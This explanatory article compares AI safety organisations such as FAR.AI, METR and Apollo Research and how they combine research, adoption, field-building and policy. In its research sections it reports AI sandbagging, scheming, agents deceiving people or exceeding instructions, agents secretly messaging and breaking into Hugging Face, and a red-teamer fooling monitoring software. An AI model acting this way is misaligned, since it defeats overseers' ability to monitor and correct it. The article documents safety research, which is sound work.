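# Vertically integrated AI safety organisations: research, deployment, field-building and policy under one roof

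## What a vertically integrated AI safety organisation does

A vertically integrated AI safety organisation, or integrated organisation for short, is a nonprofit that studies how to make artificial intelligence safer and works to get its findings used. It tests methods on large AI models, persuades developers to adopt them, brings other researchers into the field and advises governments. Most AI safety nonprofits are specialist organisations, which do only one or two of these things. The best-known attempt at an integrated organisation is FAR.AI, based in Berkeley, California.

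AI safety work tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, either because people misuse them, for instance to plan a cyberattack, or because the systems pursue something their makers did not intend. More than 100 experts contributed to the second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, which covers malicious use, malfunctions, and effects on jobs and human autonomy. According to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), the experts were unsure whether current safeguards will work on more capable systems. People in the field disagree about priorities. NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models* describes a coalition in which some researchers worry about systems that deceive their overseers or resist shutdown, while critics say this distracts from bias and the exploitation of workers today.

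### The four kinds of work

Research produces knowledge about how AI systems fail, and methods for preventing those failures. *From Discovery to Deployment*, a FAR.AI newsletter from January 2026, describes research on sandbagging, the deliberate hiding of a capability during a test. One team fine-tuned models to underperform, and an opposing team tried to identify them. Retraining a model to answer correctly was the most promising way to expose sandbagging, though the researchers still wanted a more robust method.

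Deployment work, also called adoption work, gets a safety method into the training, testing or release of real AI products. The standard example of success is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It began as safety research and became an ordinary part of building a chatbot. Outside organisations also contribute by testing models. For example, FAR.AI attacked the safeguards of models including OpenAI's GPT-5 and concluded that determined misuse remains hard to prevent.

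Field-building brings more people to work on a problem, improves their skills and helps them coordinate. In December 2025 FAR.AI brought more than 300 researchers from universities, companies and governments to San Diego for two days of talks and one-to-one meetings, timed to end just before NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

Policy work supplies governments with evidence and proposals. The European Commission has hired FAR.AI, with partners SaferAI and SecureBio, to study how advanced models could increase chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks and to test whether proposed safeguards reduce those risks. The results will inform the Commission's work under the EU's AI Act. This project is mostly technical research, so the policy and research categories overlap considerably.

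### Where the phrase comes from

In business, a company is vertically integrated when it owns several successive steps in making and selling its product, like an oil company that drills, refines and runs petrol stations. A company that only refines must buy crude oil from one set of firms and sell fuel to another. Integration frees a company from depending on these suppliers and customers, but requires it to be competent in several trades at once.

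Podcast host Nathan Labenz applied the term to FAR.AI in September 2025, in the *Full-Stack AI Safety* episode of The Cognitive Revolution. After Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's co-founder and chief executive, described the organisation's activities, Labenz remarked that it was becoming vertically integrated, "going all the way from research" to helping people put the results into production systems. He qualified the remark with "in theory". FAR.AI calls the arrangement an end-to-end pipeline. Gleave said he would love to have more competitors so that FAR.AI would not have to do so many different things.

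A nonprofit can get a safety method ready and make the case for it, but someone else always makes the final decision to use it. The business analogy doesn't hold for this last step. An oil company that buys petrol stations decides what they sell, whereas FAR.AI owns no frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models) and has no seat in government.

### FAR.AI's five stages

FAR.AI divides its pipeline into five stages. Research appears twice, before and after outsiders have had a chance to work on an idea, and policy work is split between adoption and incentives.

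| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational research | An unsolved technical problem and an in-house team | A new method or finding, usually at small scale |
| Field building | An early idea, from FAR.AI or from elsewhere | Outside researchers who extend the idea, with the help of workshops and grants |
| Applied research | The best ideas from the wider field | A prototype tested on models near the frontier in size |
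| Adoption | A vetted method, and skill in testing models | Developers who use the method and officials who understand it |
| Incentives | Evidence about how safe each model is | Reasons for developers to invest in safety, through public rankings and government advice |

FAR.AI's work on deception shows how the organisation intends to take an idea from research into practice. Its researchers began with a lie detector for AI models. One simple version is a linear probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity while the model answers. Developers could use such a detector during training to discourage dishonest answers, but a model might learn to fool the detector and continue deceiving people. Early experiments confirmed this risk and suggested that some training methods avoid it. Gleave said the method seemed to work at a small scale.

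Gleave's example of field building is AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their overseers. Redwood Research, another nonprofit, pioneered it, and FAR.AI then ran a Control Conference to get more people studying it. Gleave thinks a small research team is rarely enough and that an idea very often needs a field around it. The deception work has so far gone from FAR.AI's first experiments to its own larger ones, so the stages are less strictly sequential than the word "pipeline" implies.

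In applied research, the aim changes from exploring a method to proving that it works. Gleave wanted to try the honesty method at a scale several orders of magnitude greater, on large open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. He also wanted to attack it by training deceptive models that current techniques fail to catch, then asking whether anyone would plausibly train a model that way. If the method held up, FAR.AI could publish less deceptive and less sycophantic versions of well-known models, and developers would have no reason to prefer the originals. By January 2026 the team had presented initial findings at NeurIPS and was working on the larger versions.

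The next stage is adoption, which consists of testing models before release, consulting for their developers, building technical skill inside governments and bringing decision-makers together. Adoption is easiest when a method benefits the company that uses it. According to the summary in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*, Gleave used his opening remarks to call for safety techniques so effective that adopting them becomes a competitive advantage.

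Some methods will never pass that test because they are expensive to use and everyone, including the user, benefits only a little. The incentives stage is meant for these methods. FAR.AI can advise a government to require or encourage a method, and Gleave prefers rules that let a company choose its own technique provided it works at least as well as the best known one. FAR.AI can also create incentives through publicity. In July 2026, it began to rank leading models by how well their safeguards withstand attack, and published a minimum standard alongside the ranking (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026).

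A single job can span the whole sequence. The advert *Research Lead* offers the lead a team, a say over millions of dollars in grants to outside researchers, and influence over FAR.AI's testing of companies and advice to governments. It describes publications as useful but defines success as changing how AI companies and governments act. Gleave's reason for keeping these activities in one organisation is that when work is passed to another, often nobody there is ready to take it up.

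### How FAR.AI arrived at the model

FAR.AI began by supplying engineers and communications staff for other people's projects, which is close to the opposite of an integrated organisation. Four researchers, Ethan Perez, Adam Gleave, Scott Emmons and Claudia Shi, launched it in July 2022 as the Fund for Alignment Research. They had noticed that many academic and independent researchers wanted collaborators but had no institution through which to hire them. *Introducing the Fund for Alignment Research* offers "a technical team as a service", initially free of charge, though the early clients were mostly the founders. If demand exceeded its capacity, the fund would favour the research agendas it thought most promising.

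Legally, it was a fiscally sponsored project, meaning that an existing charity, the Players Philanthropy Fund, lent it charitable status. According to the job advert *Operations Manager* (2022), this arrangement allowed it to take on contractors but not to hire anyone directly.

By December 2023, FAR.AI had shifted its emphasis to its own research. *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023) describes it as "an AI safety research incubator and accelerator" with 12 full-time staff, five of them technical. It looked for research agendas too large for a lone academic and of little interest to a company, explored several at once and scaled up the promising ones, mostly in-house. It had also opened FAR.Labs, a shared office in Berkeley with about 40 members, and run two workshops that year, which together drew around 150 participants. Its three pillars were research, the office and field-building. They did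 not include adoption by AI companies or policy, although one of the workshops had produced a joint statement by prominent scientists with recommendations for governments.

FAR.AI added those parts later. In 2025 it held a conference in Washington that brought lawmakers and governance researchers together with technical researchers. The following January, in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), it announced a technical governance team, a fellowship programme for at least 20 people a year and a plan to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30. In July 2026 it opened an office in Singapore, its first outside the United States. It now has more than 40 staff, according to the advert *Recruiter*, and calls itself a research and adoption nonprofit. The sequence matters when judging the model because FAR.AI has several years of experience in research and events but a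 much shorter record in the later stages.

### Companies, government institutes and think tanks

Several other kinds of organisation do some of the same work, and the nonprofits among them usually specialise. In November 2026, Luisa Rodriguez's *It's still up to us in 2027* urged people to change careers and named different groups for each task: METR and Apollo for testing models, Encode and the Secure AI Project for state laws, and the Midas Project for telling the public what AI companies do. A new nonprofit, Sampura Research, is narrower still. It has raised $6.5 million to build one tool, a "judge" that combines human and AI review of a model's behaviour.

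An AI company with a safety team may cover every step from research to use, and it can put a method into its own models without outside permission. However, its safety staff work for an employer that is racing to sell the product, and NDTV Profit reports that some researchers inside the leading companies think commercial pressure is outweighing safety. This is why outsiders have a growing role. In September 2026, six US companies signed a voluntary White House accord that commits them to internal oversight teams and independent assessments of their safety practices, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.

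A government institute is backed by the state. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models and gathers scientific evidence for a government that can legislate. Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun* reports that in February 2025 the minister Peter Kyle proposed making companies' voluntary testing agreements compulsory. FAR.AI, by contrast, has no "hard power", which Gleave credits for its good relations with both companies and governments. A government institute's priorities and funding also depend on politics. In February 2025 the British institute changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" and dropped several references to social harms. Its US counterpart has about $15 million a year, and 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* puts British spending at roughly 50 times as much, adjusted for the size of the two economies.

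Think tanks mainly publish studies and train people. GovAI began ten years ago as a centre for research on AI governance, and its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) covers its research and its talent programmes. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has used job postings from 2010 to early 2026 to estimate US demand for people who build AI systems, and employee profiles to estimate the supply. Such work can shape a law or a budget. An integrated organisation also advises officials, but it draws on methods it has built and models it has tested.

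### The size of the field

The most recent organisation-by-organisation count, from September 2025, found about 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff at AI safety organisations, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical work at 68 active organisations, and about 500 did governance, advocacy and other non-technical work at 45. These figures are rough because the compiler estimated staff numbers from websites and entered one group, Apart Research, twice. The count also misses university researchers who work on safety without using the label.

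Company staff are the largest uncertainty. The count includes 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reported in March 2026 that Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, had found 119 by searching LinkedIn profiles and other public sources. Across OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, Glass.ai identified 373 safety staff, including temporary fellows, among more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the estimates were too low but would not supply their own. Replacing the count's entries for the companies Glass.ai covered with its figure gives a total of roughly 1,400. Benjamin Todd, who has long advised people on careers in the field, estimates that "thousands rather than tens of thousands" of people work on misaligned AI alone.

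All these figures probably lag behind the field. In October 2026, LinkedIn said demand for AI safety hires had risen 91% in a year, according to Segye Ilbo's *성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…‘AI 안전’ 인력 찾는 기업들*. A month earlier, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* listed a planned institute that hoped to employ 30 to 100 mathematicians by September 2027, and a funder's offer of up to $20 million to build a new safety organisation at scale. In the 2025 count, FAR.AI's 15 people made up about one fortieth of the technical field.

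## How existing organisations combine the four kinds of work

Several organisations, including FAR.AI, combine safety research with other work in two ways. Some take one method or kind of evidence from the first experiments through to use, so each team depends on another's work. Others run separate programmes, such as a laboratory, a course and a public campaign, which share a name and reputation but could mostly continue if one of the others closed.

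An organisation is vertically integrated only if it carries a method from one kind of work into the next. An oil company that bought a hotel chain would be more diversified but no more integrated. Similarly, a nonprofit does not become more integrated by teaching a course unconnected with its experiments, however good the course is. Most organisations combine integration and diversification to some degree.

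### Parallel programmes at the Center for AI Safety

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), in San Francisco, is the clearest case of parallel programmes, with work in research, field-building and advocacy. Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, and Oliver Zhang founded it in 2022. Hendrycks gives his reason for combining this work in CAIS's *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*: "Preventing extreme risks from AI requires more than just technical work." CAIS is a 501(c)(3) nonprofit (Center for AI Safety, 2025), so under US tax law it can receive tax-deductible gifts but may lobby only within limits. A sister organisation, the CAIS Action Fund, lobbies for legislation.

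The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) estimates the impact of each project idea, runs a pilot of the most promising ones, and compares the results with its forecast and with its other projects, according to its *About us* page. It then expands the project or stops it. Separate teams handle research, the computing cluster and field-building projects. This procedure judges each project on its own, but an organisation whose teams build on each other's work also needs to check whether the next team can use the result.

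Much of the research consists of benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) describes several in *AISN #45* (2024), its review of the year. One uses 3,668 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking. Another, HarmBench, standardises automated attempts to make a model produce harmful output. CAIS has also developed "circuit breakers", which interrupt a model as it begins to produce such output. In a contest with tens of thousands of dollars in prizes, getting past them took 20,000 attempts. A further paper found that scores on most benchmarks, including many meant to measure safety, rise with a model's general ability and the computing power used to train it. A better score may therefore show only that the model is more capable.

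CAIS's topics have since become more varied. In 2026 it published a benchmark for AI agents that cheat to earn rewards, a training method against political manipulation and a paper on deterrence. It also published a study of "functional wellbeing", which measures whether models behave consistently as though some experiences are good for them and others bad. These projects have little in common except that they all concern the large-scale effects of AI, and none is a later stage of another.

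Field-building at CAIS largely helps other people do research they choose themselves. Its computing cluster gives researchers free use of 256 Nvidia A100 chips. By the end of 2024 the cluster had supported about 350 researchers and 109 papers, 77 of them in 2024. CAIS later narrowed access. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster*, new outside applicants must already hold a safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, so Schmidt Sciences now makes the first selection. It also supported SafeBench, a competition for new safety benchmarks with eight prizes worth $250,000 in total.

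The courses reach people who may never train a model. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, and taught an online course based on it to 240 participants. It now offers a second introductory course with Coursera, an online education company, and a three-month fellowship on AI and society. CAIS's *AISN #79* lists data dashboards and AI Frontiers, a site for expert commentary, for the general public. One dashboard estimates the income lost in each US state to layoffs attributed to AI.

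CAIS is best known for the Statement on AI Risk of May 2023, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 700 researchers and public figures have signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The statement did not depend on any CAIS experiment, and its connection to the organisation's other work is through reputation rather than method. CAIS's standing as a research organisation probably helped attract signatures, and the publicity probably helped its other programmes.

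CAIS advises companies and officials but generally leaves others to apply its methods. HarmBench is the main example of a CAIS method reaching practical use. The US and British government institutes relied on it when they tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, though they ran the tests themselves.

CAIS and FAR.AI also work together. In May 2026 they co-hosted a workshop for more than 100 researchers and engineers on how outsiders can obtain trustworthy evidence about an AI system without unrestricted access to it. One problem on the agenda, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), was how to prove which version of a model is running, so that a user could check that it is the version outside evaluators tested. The organisers offered quick research grants afterwards. The two organisations do much the same thing at this stage, but FAR.AI says it plans to take the best outside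 ideas into its own applied research, while CAIS has no equivalent step.

### METR's evaluations

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a 501(c)(3) nonprofit in Berkeley, specialises in measuring what AI systems can do and how dangerous those capabilities are. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, started it in 2022 as ARC Evals, a division of another nonprofit, and it became independent in December 2023, according to Wikipedia's *METR*. It does a narrower range of work than CAIS, but its activities are more closely connected.

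The best example is METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how their staff used them. METR then asked whether the companies' AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

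METR tested what AI agents could do using six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. It also drew on its earlier research into how well benchmark scores predict real performance. To judge whether agents would attempt something harmful, it collected incidents from public documents, private company reports and its own tests. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

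The last step was to test whether the companies would catch a misbehaving agent. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of one, and disabled or fooled the existing monitoring software with modest effort. But the software would have caught the attack almost immediately if it had also read the private notes in which the researcher planned it, as it can read a current model's written reasoning.

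METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. It expected the danger to grow substantially within months. Events soon came close to what it had described. From May 2026, agents inside OpenAI were secretly leaving each other messages, and in July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's warning looks well judged, but an accurate assessment doesn't prevent an incident unless the developer acts on it in time.

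In 2023, METR promoted responsible scaling policies, in which a company commits in advance to stronger precautions once its models reach specified abilities. It now reviews companies' own risk assessments, including one by Anthropic on automated research. It also tests models before release, recently including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers have included its findings in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. METR has also released Hawk, its software for running large-scale evaluations, which at least one government unit uses.

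METR is vertically integrated, but only across a narrow range of work. Its research improves its tests, and the tests support public reports that developers and officials can act on. It mostly leaves the design of safeguards to developers, and it leaves large training programmes to other nonprofits. Its policy work is small by comparison, although it has hired policy staff and has a contract to advise the European AI Office on loss-of-control risks.

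Barnes, in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, lists independence and trustworthiness as METR's priorities and says it had not accepted payment from frontier developers for running evaluations. METR also cannot take donations from their employees. Refusing this money makes it harder to compete with the same companies for staff who understand how the newest models work. METR is still not fully independent, because it uses a significant amount of free access to the companies' models and could not have written the Frontier Risk Report without their permission to see internal systems.

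### Apollo Research and the monitoring business

Apollo Research takes a single problem through more steps than METR does, and has become a company to do so. It announced its formation in May 2023 and has its main office in London. It works on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend while appearing to behave well. Apollo Research's *About* lists around 36 staff, of whom roughly three-quarters are technical and four work on governance.

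Apollo began with tests for deception. The British government's AI institute hired Apollo to develop some of them, and in 2024 Apollo tested OpenAI's o1 model before release. That year it published the first evidence that leading models can scheme when a test scenario gives them a reason to. In 2025 it moved from detection to prevention. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how Apollo and OpenAI found behaviour consistent with scheming in controlled tests of several companies' models, then tried an early method for reducing it.

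Apollo has since extended its work in both directions. In research, it now prioritises understanding how scheming arises during training. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) explains that tests of today's models cannot show what the next generation will do. Models are also getting better at recognising when they are being overseen, and they appear better behaved when they reason about oversight. Good test results may therefore be weaker evidence of good behaviour than they used to be.

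Apollo sells a monitoring product called Watcher to businesses that use AI agents to write software. One part blocks an agent's dangerous actions as they happen or steers the agent back to its task. The other lets a security team review what its agents have done. Apollo's research staff build the monitors, its product staff put them into use, and customers' experience helps both teams improve them. Apollo also publishes findings so that frontier developers can improve their own monitoring. According to Apollo Research's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI*, Watcher now monitors trillions of tokens (words or parts of words that a model reads or writes) a month.

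Apollo is the most complete example of vertical integration among these organisations, because people outside it use its product, Watcher, every day and its researchers learn from their experience. But Watcher has moved some way from the original problem of scheming, since it also looks for agents that leak passwords or exceed their instructions. Customers have an immediate reason to pay for protection against leaks, but it is less certain that they will pay for protection against a model that conceals its goals. Sales alone will not show that Apollo has made scheming less likely.

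Apollo also tests the monitoring systems that developers build. It ran one pilot with Anthropic and another with OpenAI in September 2026, and is helping OpenAI fix the weaknesses it found. It has since concluded that outsiders who see only a finished model are brought in too late. In *Our blog*, Apollo Research argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. In November it announced a four-month pilot that embeds six evaluators in OpenAI's training, testing and internal use of models.

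The governance team works on the same subject, advising governments on loss of control, companies' internal use of unreleased models and the automation of AI research. Its head, Charlotte Stix, led the chapter on loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Apollo planned to open a Washington office in June 2026, and in September its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, testified to the US Senate about scheming. Apollo leaves most field-building to other organisations.

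Funding was part of the background to Apollo's change of legal form. Like FAR.AI, Apollo began as a fiscally sponsored nonprofit. In December 2024, it was still looking for philanthropic funders who would commit millions of dollars on a recurring basis, and its leaders were spending a lot of their time on fundraising (Apollo Research, 2024). In January 2026, it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. Apollo said it made the change because of growing demand, which it expected a nonprofit would struggle to meet at scale (Apollo Research, 2026).

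The new company bought the nonprofit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuation firm. An investment firm, 50Y, led the first funding round, and philanthropy still pays for some of the governance and research work. To protect the mission, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission before other considerations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is the first to hold such a seat, and a second will be reserved once the board grows to six. These protections are untested, since the company has not yet had to choose publicly between its mission and a large customer.

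Apollo no longer counts as an integrated organisation under the definition used here, because it is no longer a nonprofit. It is still relevant to the comparison because it achieved adoption by selling something, whereas FAR.AI will have to do so through persuasion, free publication or regulation.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's change of course

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, moved away from technical research because it came to believe this work would not succeed in time. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it is by far the oldest of these organisations. At first it hoped to build safe advanced AI itself. It later concentrated on mathematical questions, such as how a machine should make decisions when it is part of the world it reasons about. At the end of 2020 it announced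 that its main research effort of the previous few years had not worked out.

In January 2024 MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. He thought research on aligning AI with human intentions had progressed too slowly and was very unlikely to succeed before someone built AI more capable than people. MIRI wants governments to agree to halt progress towards such systems until scientists understand them far better. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made this case to general readers in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

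MIRI is still a 501(c)(3) and still does some research. Its technical governance team studies how an international halt might work, including how countries could check that others were complying. MIRI's research and public campaign both support the demand for a halt, which makes it more unified than CAIS, even though it does fewer kinds of work. MIRI wants developers to stop, and it has no adoption programme because adoption work assumes that they will continue and can do so more safely.

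MIRI and FAR.AI disagree mainly about whether technical methods can be ready in time. FAR.AI is betting that it can make some of them good and cheap enough for developers to want them. If Bourgon is right, such improvements may make a dangerous race look safer than it is. If he is wrong, MIRI has given up much of its technical work in favour of a treaty that may never have enough political support. MIRI has produced fewer methods that developers use than Apollo or METR have, but this is a poor test of a strategy aimed at governments and the public.

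The two strategies overlap. Countries that agreed to slow down would need evidence that their rivals were doing the same. Participants at the workshop that FAR.AI and CAIS held in May 2026 discussed this use of verification methods, among others. Some were studying whether sensors could detect what kind of work a data centre is doing from its power consumption, and others were working on proofs of how much computation a company had used in training. An organisation could work on these methods without deciding whether a halt is desirable.

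### GovAI as a specialist

GovAI, by contrast, does policy research and trains people, and leaves the development of safety methods to others. It began about ten years ago and exists because decision-makers lack information about AI and government bodies in particular lack expert staff. At the end of 2025 it had 40 full-time staff, including people in visiting positions. It spent $11.9 million that year, almost twice as much as in 2024. It is an independent nonprofit with a British subsidiary, and its funders include Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy.

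A specialist organisation can add a step that technical organisations often leave out. Companies test whether their models can provide information that would help someone make a biological weapon, but a minister cannot work out from a test score how many people might die. GovAI's Luca Righetti built a simple risk model to connect the two, using historical cases and the judgement of experts and forecasters. He estimated that if AI enabled an extra 10% of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1%. That is equivalent to about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. The underlying forecasts were all highly uncertain, so the method is more valuable than the exact result.

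The 10-percentage-point figure in that example is an assumption, and measuring it would require experiments with people and models. GovAI can interpret such evidence but relies on other organisations to produce much of it. An integrated organisation can in principle produce and interpret it, although its staff may be less skilled at economics or law than GovAI's. GovAI also studies the effect of AI on jobs and the cost of building data centres in the United Arab Emirates, subjects that would fit poorly into FAR.AI's pipeline.

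GovAI reaches companies and governments mainly through its advice and its staff. It comments on the safety frameworks in which developers say what risks they will accept. Its director of policy and research, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for the most capable models. GovAI also lends staff to the British government and the OECD.

GovAI's training is highly selective. About 80 people took part in its three-month fellowships in 2025, and there were 18,000 applications. Around 60% of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. That is encouraging, but GovAI may be selecting people who would have found such jobs anyway. Even in a specialist organisation like this, one programme can supply another, since the fellows also do supervised research and GovAI gave permanent jobs to three of its former visiting scholars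 in 2025.

Concordia AI, a social enterprise that Brian Tse founded in Beijing in 2020, publishes research on AI safety in China, brings Chinese and foreign experts together and advises on policy. In 2025 it worked with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed developer of AI models, on a framework for managing the risks of advanced systems. One of its staff, Kwan Yee Ng, helped write the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Concordia's range of work resembles that of CAIS, but much of its value comes from connecting China and the United States, whose companies and officials have few other ways to discuss AI safety.

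### What each arrangement risks

In a pipeline, the people who discovered a method's weaknesses can tell the people who apply it, and problems that appear in use can change the research. But the parts may fail together. If scheming turned out to be rare or easy to prevent, Apollo's researchers and policy staff would both lose much of their purpose, and there would be less reason to use Watcher.

Parallel programmes spread this risk. CAIS could abandon a benchmark without harming its textbook, or close the cluster without affecting its newsletter. But its leaders have to divide their attention among activities that need different skills, and they cannot assume that success in one will improve another. A shared name is also a risk as well as a benefit. An academic who dislikes the CAIS Action Fund's position on a law may become less willing to attend a CAIS workshop on an unrelated subject.

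FAR.AI has both arrangements. Its work on deception is becoming a pipeline, while its shared office and many of its events serve the whole field, including people whose ideas FAR.AI will never develop. It is the only one of these organisations that treats field-building as a step in the same sequence as research and adoption. The deception work has not yet completed that sequence, so the case for including field-building rests more on FAR.AI's reasoning than on results.

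In the table, "partly" means that an organisation does a limited amount of the work or only one form of it. Adoption includes testing models for their developers.

| Organisation | Research | Adoption | Field-building | Policy | Legal form | Main route to influence | Main exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nonprofit | Methods and tests that developers or governments take up | Needs skill in many trades; short record in the later stages |
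| CAIS | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | 501(c)(3) | Benchmarks, support for researchers and public statements | One reputation shared by unrelated programmes |
| METR | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | 501(c)(3) | Independent assessments of frontier developers | Developers control its access to internal models |
| Apollo Research | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Public benefit corporation | Tests for developers and a commercial monitoring product | Pressure from customers and investors |
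| MIRI | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | 501(c)(3) | Public argument for an international halt | Depends on a large change in political opinion |
| GovAI | Partly (mainly policy) | Partly | Yes | Yes | Nonprofit with a UK subsidiary | Expert advice and former fellows in influential jobs | Relies on others for much of its technical evidence |
| Concordia AI | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Social enterprise | Contact between Chinese and foreign experts | Relations between China and other countries |

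## Deciding what to do in-house and what to leave to others

The main argument for an integrated organisation, which Gleave made in his interview on The Cognitive Revolution, is that safety work is often lost when one organisation hands it to another. The route from a research idea to its use in products can be long, and he said that nonprofits usually pick one niche along it. They develop something and try to pass it on, but very often nobody is there to receive it and "the baton just gets dropped". FAR.AI therefore works on all five stages itself. Gleave compared this with a startup, where the same small company often has to build the product and find its customers.

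He conceded that specialists have many advantages, including much greater focus. He also wants more competitors and would consider spinning out some activities. His case for integration therefore depends on a shortage of capable partners, and it should weaken as the field grows.

Gleave did not name a method that had disappeared in this way or estimate how often it happens. The remedy also depends on why the hand-off failed. If no suitable recipient exists, somebody has to create one, and doing the work in-house is one way to do that, but better communication may be enough if a recipient exists and never hears about the work.

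Jailbreaks, techniques for getting round a model's safeguards, are an example of the second problem. Developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) recommends a disclosure system like the one cybersecurity built decades ago. This would make it easier for researchers to pass their findings to developers without merging the two groups' work.

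Some hand-offs between separate organisations already succeed. FAR.AI reports in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that OpenAI and Google made fixes to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro after it shared its findings with them. AI control has also spread beyond Redwood Research. These examples are too few to show how often hand-offs fail.

### The economics of make or buy

Companies face a similar choice, which economists call "make or buy". A carmaker, for example, can produce its own tyres or order them from a supplier. Coase (1937) approached this choice in *The Nature of the Firm* by asking why firms exist. Economists of his day said that prices directed workers and materials to where they were most valuable. But a worker who changes departments usually does so because a manager tells him to.

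Coase argued that firms exist because using a market has costs. A buyer has to find out the relevant prices and negotiate a contract for each purchase. A long contract saves repeated negotiation, but the further ahead it runs, the less the buyer can specify what the supplier should do. Employment avoids this problem because the employee agrees to follow instructions within certain limits, and the employer can decide the details later.

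He also explained why one giant firm doesn't do everything. As a firm grows, extra activities may become harder to organise, and its managers may put people and equipment to poorer use. Both problems get worse when the activities are dissimilar or far apart. A firm tends to grow until doing one more activity in-house costs as much as buying it from others. Dissimilarity is a difficulty for FAR.AI, whose staff train models, run conferences and brief officials.

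Williamson's Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), set out which activities belong inside a firm. Markets work well for generic things, because a dissatisfied buyer can go elsewhere, but less well when the parties have invested in "specific assets", meaning equipment, skills or knowledge that would lose value in any other use. Many suppliers may compete for the original contract, but the winner learns things its rivals don't know, and soon the buyer and supplier depend on each other. If something happens that the contract doesn't cover, each can exploit the other's dependence, whereas a manager can settle the matter if both are under common ownership.

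Ownership also has drawbacks. An independent supplier keeps its profits, so it has a stronger incentive to do well than a department does. Williamson argues that a large firm can't solve this by promising to leave each department alone and intervene only when this would help, because nobody can enforce the promise. If firms could keep it, bigger would always be better. But the owner controls the accounts and can shift gains to itself, careless use of equipment is discovered late, and a larger firm offers more scope for internal politics. A nonprofit has the same problem if its director promises the research team independence and then moves the team's engineers to an urgent government contract.

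### What carries over to nonprofits

Much of this theory applies to organisations that sell nothing. Research contracts are especially hard to write, since nobody knows in advance what the results will be. Safety work also produces specific knowledge. An engineer who has spent a year learning how models fool one kind of lie detector knows things that the published paper leaves out, and a new team would have to rediscover them. Conference venues and bookkeeping are generic, so an integrated organisation has little reason to provide them itself.

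The largest difference is that nobody buys the finished work. A refinery will pay for the crude oil it needs, which attracts suppliers. A safety method that benefits everyone slightly may attract no buyer, however good it is. A nonprofit must then do the next stage itself, find a donor to pay someone else to do it, or let the work stop. Coase and Williamson mostly compare two ways of getting something done, whereas Gleave worries that it won't get done at all.

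The lack of a price also removes a check on growth. Coase pointed out that a firm has to organise work more cheaply than the market, because people can always go back to the market if it doesn't. A nonprofit's weak policy team can survive for years if donors like the organisation as a whole. But nonprofits have no owners motivated by keeping the profits, so they lose less incentive than firms do when they combine. They also have less reason to exploit each other's dependence, since they often want the same result, although they compete for grants, staff and credit.

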